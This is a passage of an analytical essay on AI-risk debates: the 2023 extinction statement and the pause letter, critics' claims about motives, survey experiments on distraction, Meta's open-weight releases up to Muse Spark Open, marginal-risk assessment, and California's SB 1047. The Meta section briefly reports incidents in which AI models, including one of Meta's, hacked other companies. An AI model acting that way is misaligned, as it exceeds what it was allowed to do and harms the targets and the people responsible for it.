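The statement compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, but the signers did not claim that extinction from AI was as likely as a pandemic or that it would happen soon. The Center made a stronger claim in the headline of its press release, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". It also quoted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in the release, and Hendrycks argued that countries had cooperated to reduce the danger of nuclear war and should make the same effort for AI.

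That history suggests that rival states can cooperate against a danger whose worst form has never occurred. The comparison is less helpful as evidence that the danger from AI is real. Governments had seen Hiroshima by the time they negotiated over nuclear weapons, and pandemics have killed millions. The case that AI could cause extinction rested on arguments about systems nobody had built yet.

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had signed the pause letter, defends the comparison in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He takes commercial aviation as a rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight, and he would not accept a higher risk from a technology that threatened the species. By that standard,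 even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is ten thousand times too high.

The usual objection is that this principle could forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a terrible enough result. Price answers that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny, and that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. His argument therefore depends on how much their judgement can be trusted. It also supports only taking the risk seriously, which someone could do by funding safety research without supporting a pause.

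The Center relied heavily on expertise. Its press release lists three Turing Award winners, writers of standard textbooks, and the two most cited computer scientists, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. These people know how the systems work, which is a good reason to listen to them. But citations measure influence on past research, and nobody has a record of correctly predicting how a superintelligence behaves. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) observes that leading experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagree so widely that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

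A signature also reveals little about what the signer believes. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement and then wrote on his blog that he did not think AI threatened human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, deserved serious attention without panic.

### The motives alleged

The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the statement was a marketing ploy. The suspicion was that describing AI as powerful enough to end the world would make people think it was worth buying. In a June editorial, *Nature* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price objected that the editors were casting doubt on scientists' motives on a question where wrongly dismissing a warning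 could be disastrous. He accepted that a critic may raise an adviser's motives where they affect the credibility of the advice.

Other critics suspected regulatory capture. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, wrote that Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were promoting rules costly enough to protect the leading companies from start-ups. This is hard to square with the charge in *Nature* that companies warn of disaster to avoid regulation, though a company could want both strict licensing for future models and few rules for present products. Schneier and Sanders report that large American companies did ask the European Union to exempt their general-purpose AI from its tightest rules. Such lobbying is better evidence of what a company wants than a signature on a public statement.

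Schneier and Sanders divide the participants into "doomsayers" who fear extinction, "reformers" who oppose present harms such as biased policing, and "warriors" who speak of national security and competition with China. They think each group's vocabulary helps reveal its motives. They suggest that doomsayers are attached to the idea that their own inventions have no limits, and that longtermism influences some of them. They think the warriors include people with genuine security concerns and people who want money.

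Despite its title, the essay does not treat the factions alike. It agrees with the reformers and traces their motives to experience of discrimination and ties to vulnerable communities. Its evidence against the doomsayers is weaker, and includes what Musk "reportedly believes" about who should have children and views widely attributed to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Even if both reports are true, they are not evidence of Hinton's or Bengio's motives.

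The evidence against Musk is stronger. He incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the pause letter, and announced the company in July. The Future of Life Institute listed him among the signatories only as head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. A newcomer with no model would lose nothing from a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 and might gain time to catch up, so readers had good reason to know about the company. But Musk had warned about AI for years before he had a competing product. He did not write the letter, and his interest in X.AI does not explain why thousands of academics signed it.

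Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, objected on different grounds in 2023, pointing out that some signatories of such appeals could stop the work themselves. That is true of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, but of very few of the professors. The usual reply is that if one company stopped, the others would continue. In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute said it believed the leading laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue.

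This reply explains why no company stopped alone, but not why the three heads declined to sign a letter that asked everyone to stop together and called for government action if companies would not. They could also have promised to pause if their competitors did, which would have committed them to nothing unless the others agreed. Their doubts about whether a pause would be useful may explain this, but so may their commercial interests, and their signatures on the later statement don't help to decide between the two explanations.

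### What some signatories gave as their reasons

For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) contacted signatories of the pause letter. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 of the contributors, and the others answered written questions. Contributors included retired and active researchers, law professors and company heads.

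Almost none of them signed in the hope of getting a pause, and most did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe. One had not read the whole letter. Two computer scientists signed despite rejecting much of what it said. Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons were wrong but signed because the famous names gave the letter a chance of reaching the public.

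These signatories of the pause letter mainly wanted to influence other people. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought signatures alone would change nothing. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, and believed they had slowed down a little. Others wanted the public to pay attention. Many worried chiefly about harms that had already begun or seemed close, such as misinformation, fraud, job losses, underpaid data workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was among the minority who feared extinction most. He argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

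Some of them worried about access as well as speed. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor and lifelong supporter of open-source software, was deeply uncomfortable about whether developers should publish such models. Benjamin Rosman, who leads a robotics laboratory in South Africa, did not think the largest models needed to be publicly accessible.

If these answers are honest, critics were right that signatories wanted publicity, but most signatories wanted it for a set of problems with AI. The answers also weaken the claim that signing meant caring about extinction instead of present harms. But the number of signatures is not a reliable count of the experts who accepted the letter's argument.

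The interviews have serious limits as evidence of motive. About three-quarters of the people contacted contributed nothing, and Struckman and Kupiec call their sample small and biased. They wrote the paper for a university course, without peer review, and each interviewee approved how it represented them. People may not know their own motives, and few would tell an interviewer that they signed to look important. The interviews also took place after it was clear that no pause had happened, so some signatories may have remembered being less hopeful than they were. Struckman and Kupiec did not compare the interviewees' answers with emails or other records from before the signing.

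### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction charge is partly about motives, because it suggests that companies talk about the future to avoid questions about the present. It also makes a factual claim about effects, which could be true even if everyone who warns of extinction is sincere. Swoboda and colleagues set out the factual claim as an argument with two premises. According to the first, discussion of existential risk, which they mostly take to mean extinction, has four effects:

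- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies centre public discussion on future risks.
- It leads politicians to direct their proposals at future AI.

The second premise is that, if these effects occur, the discussion distracts from harms that AI causes today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the philosophers doubt both.

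Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the philosophers think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives were already influential, and in industries such as tobacco and energy they usually played down the dangers of their products. A company that exaggerated the danger would risk provoking the regulation it hoped to avoid. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and the governor of California signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk. The philosophers also deny that the total amount of attention is always fixed, since worry about one AI risk may lead people to worry about others.

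They concede that there may be some trade-offs. Someone worried about discrimination might want developers to remove biased material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective. They also acknowledge that the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk, though they consider this normal for an international meeting. Critics could reasonably cite the summit as a case where one danger took up time that governments might have given to others.

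The paper's evidence about attention comes from Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI* (2023), which found that searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown, as had funding for AI ethics organisations. This rules out a collapse of interest, but interest in present harms might still have grown faster without the warnings about extinction. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper that cites Grunewald, works for the Future of Life Institute, so readers have a reason to check the evidence.

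Experiments can partly solve the problem of comparison. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

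Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If the distraction charge were right, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences between the two groups. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many comparisons in the study. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

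| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Whether AI could cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Whether AI could cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
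| Size of the impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Size of the impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences count against the distraction charge, though only the first is statistically clear. The one that supports it, the lower impact rating in the second experiment, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

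Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025), concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. Her wording fits the evidence better, because the experiments measured how a few headlines affected people's answers in the same survey, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

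The ratings also let people express more worry about one danger without expressing less about another. A legislature has time for a limited number of hearings, a newspaper has limited space, and a foundation that funds one project has less money for the next. The distraction charge is most plausible for institutions like these, which the experiments did not cover.

Some campaigners now doubt that warnings about extinction move the public much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that such warnings have failed to produce sustained mobilisation, and that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Its authors work for advocacy, communications and policy organisations, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work. If they are right, talk of extinction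 is a poor way to distract or rally the public.

Researchers could test the charge as it applies to legislators by counting the hearings, bills and staff hours devoted to bias, surveillance and working conditions before and after the two statements of 2023. They would then have to estimate what the numbers would have been without the statements, which would be difficult because ChatGPT had drawn politicians' attention to AI only months earlier.

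## Meta's open models, from Llama to Muse

After OpenAI closed its models, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, became the most prominent American company to publish the weights of its best language models. By 2026 it was keeping its newest models closed and publishing smaller or older ones. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has argued for wide distribution throughout. Critics have called the policy a business strategy, and much of the evidence for that view comes from Zuckerberg himself.

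### What Meta said and what it released

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. This restriction was fragile because every approved user received a complete copy of the weights, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks. In July Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence.

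| Date | What Meta said | What it released |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Researchers may apply for access, for non-commercial use | LLaMA, whose weights leaked within about a week |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 is open source and free for research and business | Llama 2 weights, with limits on use |
| July 2024 | Open source is "necessary for a positive AI future" | Llama 3.1 weights, up to 405 billion parameters |
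| April 2025 | Llama 4 includes the first open-weight models built to handle several media | Weights of two Llama 4 models, but not of the largest, Behemoth |
| July 2025 | Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source" | No model |
| April 2026 | Later Muse models will include open ones | Muse Spark, closed |
| 10 August 2026 | Weights for a version of Muse Spark 1.2 will follow within weeks | Muse Glimmer weights, 30 billion parameters |
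| 2 September 2026 | No answer on whether the new model's weights will follow | Muse Spark 1.3, closed |
| 15 October 2026 | "We want everyone to have access to the best models" | Muse Spark Open weights, 816 billion parameters |

Meta kept its August promise 66 days later by releasing Muse Spark Open. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that the company started from Muse Spark 1.2 and gave it further safety training. Version 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market when Zuckerberg made the promise, according to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. By the time of the release, Meta had newer models, including Muse Wonder, which Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, describes as more advanced and proprietary. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer,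 said that, for security and performance reasons, the company generally does not open its most advanced technology.

The change began before Muse. In 2024, Zuckerberg said on a podcast that a large enough change in capability might make a model unsafe to publish (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, he cited "novel safety concerns" as the reason to be careful about publishing models. As a further reason, he told investors on an earnings call the same day that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, and that Meta wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors.

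Wang said Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed for safety reasons. In Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'* (2026), he said that Meta can reduce risks in many ways when it runs a model inside its own products, but that this is much harder once the weights are public. The model had set off internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks. Yet six months after the closed launch, Meta released the weights of a later version. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company said that the model had met its release thresholds and that a full evaluation report would follow. Outsiders could run their own tests in the meantime, but any serious finding would have come too late to stop the release.

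### The case for wide distribution

Zuckerberg makes his fullest argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the 6,500-word essay he published with Muse Glimmer. He argues that people want incompatible things, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people and institutions are strong enough to check one another. He told Axios in *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others discuss.

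He asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer and could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better representation. He reasons the same way about hacking. One person with superhuman skill could break into almost any system, but if everyone had that skill, owners would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

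A serious objection to gated access is that whoever decides which users are trustworthy gains power over all of them, and may use it badly or hand it to a successor who does. Published weights protect users from the developer, which can't raise the price of a copy they already hold or change how it behaves. Other companies can host the same model and compete on price. As long as several developers have strong models, each has a reason to expose the others' failures.

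The argument is weaker where access is wide but unequal. PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, notes that Zuckerberg leaves out this case. Two litigants may have the same AI lawyer while one can pay for a thousand times as much computing power. Zuckerberg's own discussion of crime relies on inequality, because he expects police and other defenders to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. On that account, the public is safe because its defenders are stronger, and equal access alone would not ensure that they are.

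He is more cautious about biology and admits that history offers little guidance on how likely an attack is. He would control dangerous materials instead of knowledge, speed up the approval of treatments, and change course if "harmful examples emerge". Waiting for such examples has the same weakness as the "demonstrated harms" standard in the July 2026 letter on open weights, which Meta signed, because the first example may come only after the weights are public.

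Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, questioned whether anyone would be in control. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. If owners cannot control their systems, giving systems to more owners does not create a balance of power among people. Zuckerberg expects the market to solve this, because billions of people will not adopt agents they cannot trust. However, people could come to trust agents that behave well in ordinary use but fail in untested situations.

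He also concedes that a self-improving AI might command more intelligence than everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and other large companies build enough computing power to keep up and devote most of it to the public's goals. The public would then depend on a few companies to keep sharing their computing power.

In the same essay, Zuckerberg promises everyone a personal agent, which Meta would offer free or at low cost. People could use the model behind the agent, but Meta could still change or withdraw it. The balance-of-power argument therefore supports publishing weights more strongly than it supports this product.

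### The comparison with open-source software

In his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system. Large technology companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, an older system, but Linux overtook them because it cost less and anyone could modify it. Zuckerberg wrote that Linux also became more secure as more people worked on it, and he expected AI to develop the same way.

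Much of the comparison holds. A hospital or a small company can adapt an open-weight model and run it without sending private data to a supplier. Researchers can study a fixed copy and repeat one another's experiments, which is difficult when a company keeps changing the model behind its service. Open models also help people defend computer systems. Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face, which he says relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident.

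The comparison with open-source software fails in other respects. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and see why it is wrong. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way, so outsiders find most flaws by running the model and watching what it does. Having the weights still helps, because it lets them run as many tests as they can afford and examine the model's internal calculations.

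Open-source projects also improve through contributions. Someone who fixes a bug in Linux can send the fix back, and the next version will include it. But retraining Llama produces a separate variant, and Meta still trains the next model on its own machines with its own data. Outsiders improve the software for running models, which benefits Meta, but they have much less influence over the model itself than programmers have over Linux.

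The comparison with open-source software is least useful when the danger comes from what the model can do. Repairing a program removes the weakness an attacker would have used. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the weakness is in the human body, and correcting the model does not repair it. Hacking is a better case for openness because defenders can use the same model to find flaws in their own code, though someone still has to look. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, an open-source program that protected much of the web's traffic, for two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

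### What Meta gains from cheap models

The commercial explanation starts with advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land. Meta uses AI to choose posts, place advertisements and run its assistants, so it needs language models mainly to make money elsewhere. Suppose a company earns $100 a year from each user's attention and spends $10 of it on AI. If competition from free models cuts that cost to $4, the company gains $6. A company that sells the AI for $10 loses the same amount.

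Publishing a good model helps bring the price down. Customers who can download one will pay less for a rival's service, and developers who build tools around it produce software that Meta can use for free. If Meta's design becomes the industry standard, no competitor can charge Meta for access or dictate what it may build. The software writer Joel Spolsky described this strategy in 2002, when he wrote that smart companies try to make the products people use alongside theirs as cheap as possible.

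Zuckerberg stated nearly all of this himself. In the 2024 letter, he wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue "like it does for closed providers". He complained that Apple limits what Meta can offer on iPhones, and Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'* presented this as a leading reason for his policy. He also recalled that Meta had saved billions by publishing its designs for servers and data centres. On the 2024 podcast, he said that if outsiders found ways to run models 10% more efficiently, Meta would save billions or tens of billions of dollars.

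Zuckerberg has not hidden these interests, so a critic would be wrong to call them hidden. They also don't count against what he says about power, but they do suggest that his support for openness is conditional. If he favours open models partly because Meta does not sell its models, he has less reason to favour them once it does.

By 2026 Meta had moved in that direction. In July it opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through its own service. In the August essay Zuckerberg described an auction in which people would pay for additional computing power. Under the licence for Muse Spark Open, a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement to sell the model as a hosted service. That clause limits the sellers who would otherwise compete on price, so a company that only wanted AI to be cheap would have less reason to include it.

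The August essay was also less candid than the 2024 letter. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in it and none of "advertising". In a report on the Muse Glimmer launch, Nolan suggests further motives, such as regaining momentum after disappointing models, reassuring investors, and giving Meta a political argument for government support. These are plausible, but Nolan offers no internal evidence for them.

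The releases alone don't show which motive mattered most. A company might hold back its strongest model out of concern for safety, until it had tested the model and trained it to refuse dangerous requests, or out of concern for revenue, until it had something better to sell. In either case it would end up publishing an older model, and Wang's mention of both security and performance is consistent with either motive. Records of when Meta finished its safety tests and what its executives were waiting for would be better evidence.

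Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. Lane wanted as many competitors as possible.

### The accusations of autumn 2023

The same interests were at issue in a public quarrel days before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In a reply on X to Max Tegmark, then president of the Future of Life Institute, Meta's Yann LeCun accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He said Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. If they succeeded, LeCun argued, a small number of companies would control AI.

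Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, made a similar charge in the *Australian Financial Review*. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He particularly opposed proposals to require licenses for large models.

Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's remarks and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which did not fit the idea of a conspiracy by large companies. Ng answered that he had not alleged a conspiracy and knew Hinton was sincere. He still thought exaggerated fears did harm by putting students off the field and encouraging licensing rules that would crush open source.

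By the end of the exchange, Ng was arguing about consequences and no longer discussing Hinton's motives. LeCun had made a similar distinction from the start, accusing the three executives of self-interest and the three professors only of helping them. This is Yandle's pattern of Baptists and bootleggers. Hinton's resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that the executives who stayed in their jobs are.

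The evidence about those executives is mixed. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to license the most powerful models, and a licensing system could have kept smaller rivals out. But OpenAI wrote that month, in *Governance of Superintelligence*, that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. That proposal would have posed little threat to a start-up far from the frontier, and more to Meta, which was close to the frontier and published its weights.

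The same suspicion could apply to LeCun, whose employer gained from the policy he defended, and to Ng, who invested in AI start-ups that could build on free models. Neither fact shows that licensing would have been wise. On 31 October both men signed a statement organized by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The statement argued that hasty regulation could concentrate power and that openness could make AI safer. It was more useful than the accusations because opponents could answer its reasons without guessing at anyone's motives.

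### Open-washing

LeCun and Zuckerberg both called Llama "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, rejected that description in July 2023. Open-source licences let anyone use software for any purpose, but the Llama 2 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, and barred everyone from using the model's output to improve competing language models. Open-washing means calling a product open to gain goodwill or legal advantages while withholding much of what the word implies.

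In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West examined models, data, labour, programming frameworks and computing power separately. They found that a company may open one of these while keeping control of the others. An open model can offer transparency and let others reuse it and build on it. The paper puts projects that publish weights, training data and code, such as EleutherAI's Pythia, at one end of the range of openness. Llama, which was released with its weights but little information about its data, is at the other end.

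The paper argues that even full openness does not by itself spread power, because few organizations can afford the computers needed to train a large model or serve it to millions of people. Companies can also profit from what they give away. For example, developers who learn PyTorch, a framework Meta created and published, write code that fits easily into Meta's systems and make good recruits for the company. The paper also criticizes closed developers for using safety as an argument when they lobby against openness.

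Its central claim is only about openness, and it allows for a modest benefit. A university that could never train Llama can still study it, and a small company can still choose among several hosts. But the claim counts against Zuckerberg's suggestion that distributing models will create a balance of power, because the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model are useful mainly to people with the machines to run it. Meta's own example of home use required two high-end Apple desktops with about a terabyte of memory between them.

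Meta has since become more careful in some of its language. In the October announcement it accurately called Muse Spark Open "open-weight", though in the August essay Zuckerberg still wrote of Meta's "open source" models. Riley reports that Muse Spark Open's licence bars military and critical infrastructure uses and requires products to display a label. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* contrasts the licence with the permissive ones of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which set no revenue limit on hosting. But Meta does let developers use the model to train smaller ones, which is consistent with Zuckerberg's public defence of distillation and more generous than the Llama 2 licence.

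The open-source label can have legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models.

### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to judge open models without judging the people who release them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), they argue that the risk that matters is the marginal risk, meaning the additional risk from an open model compared with what people could already do using closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It isn't enough to show that an open model can write a fraudulent email if criminals already write them easily. They ask anyone who claims a danger to take six steps:

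1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied the test to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some of the steps. Studies of biological weapons, for instance, had shown that models could supply dangerous information, but not that the information was hard to find elsewhere. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They reached a different conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image generators had made these much easier to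 produce and defences were poor.

The test is fair to both sides, but its result depends on the baseline. Suppose that each of five releases raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points over the release before. Each increase looks minor, but together they add ten points. A regulator would need to compare a new model with both the previous release and a world that had no open models of that kind. It would also have to act before the evidence was complete, because nobody can reverse a release.

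In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report ordered by President Biden in his executive order on AI. The agency compared the risks and benefits of open weights with those of closed models and existing technology, and concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, collect evidence about risks, set thresholds for concern, and keep the ability to restrict a model later. Meta welcomed the conclusion, which suited its interests, but the agency's reasons did not depend on whether Meta made money from Llama.

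President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open models. The evidence has changed more than the policy. In 2024 the strongest open models could not carry out long hacking operations on their own. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in 2026 provided the kind of measurement the NTIA had wanted. It found that the open model had substantial offensive skill but was well behind the leading closed models. Wang's account of biological alerts at Meta is also new. Such alerts are a reason to look further, but they do not measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do.

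The test can be applied to a current model, Muse Spark Open. In Meta's own comparison, which Riley describes, Kimi K3 scored 85 on a coding test called Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, so an attacker who mainly needed a programmer already had a better free model. On MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can choose and combine unfamiliar software tools, Muse Spark Open scored 89.2 and beat every rival listed. If its release increased the risk of misuse, the increase more likely came from this skill, which an agent needs when it attacks a system. Neither benchmark measures harm, so evaluators would have to remove the model's safety training, test it on attacks, and compare the results with those of open models that were already available.

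## California's SB 1047 and its opponents

In July 2024, federal officials were advising the government not to restrict open model weights for the time being. California's legislature was meanwhile preparing to require safety measures for the most expensive models, open or closed. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced Senate Bill 1047 that February. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Opponents said the bill would ruin start-ups and end open-source AI, and each side accused the other of acting for money.

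### What the final text required

The final version, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. A fine-tuned version of a covered model (one trained further on new data) was itself covered only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the numbers of operations, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

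The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, an exception that resembles the marginal-risk test.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents.

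SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down training and the copies they controlled. A company that had published its weights did not have to be able to shut down copies controlled by others.

Only the state's attorney general could sue over safety violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages, or a court order before any harm occurred.

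Early versions of the bill were stricter and also covered models expected to match the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, whatever they cost. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the last amendments to 19 and 22 August. In those amendments, legislators replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take reasonable care, and added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. They also replaced a proposed regulatory agency with a smaller board, limited most penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat, and removed criminal penalties for lying in safety certifications.

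*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that some venture capital firms spread a rumour that the bill would send start-up founders to jail. The rumour had a small basis in the earlier perjury clause, but that clause concerned false statements to the state by developers of covered models, and few start-up founders would ever have had to submit a statement.

### A large developer, a start-up and a university

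A company that spent $200 million on computing power to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had all the duties above. A first violation that led to a death could have brought penalties of up to $20 million, plus damages. If the company had kept the model closed, it could have met the shutdown duty by turning off its own service.

Publishing the weights would have been harder to reconcile with the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) said liability covered models that developers "directly control", but the final text applied that limit to shutdowns and some other duties, not to the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Developers would have had to consider what other people might do with modified copies. If a model's safety depended on refusals that users could easily remove, the company might not have been allowed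 to publish it.

A start-up that spent $8 million fine-tuning an open-weight model would have been below the $10 million threshold, so it would not have been a developer under the bill, however many operations it used. It would not have needed a safety plan, audit or shutdown mechanism.

The bill was less clear about who would be responsible for the start-up's version. Legislators apparently meant to hold the original developer responsible for lightly modified copies, which they called derivatives. But they defined a fine-tuned derivative as one whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the cheap versions that most people make. It looks like a drafting error, and a court might have read the clause more broadly. Either way, the bill required the original developer's safety plan to explain how its tests dealt with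 later fine-tuning.

A university group that trained a model for $2 million would have been far below the bill's $100 million threshold. Public universities may have been exempt whatever they spent, because the bill defined a developer as a "person" and defined a person to include only nongovernmental bodies. Private universities had no such exemption, but the bill would have covered them only if they spent more than $100 million on one model. The bill also provided for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others, if the legislature funded it.

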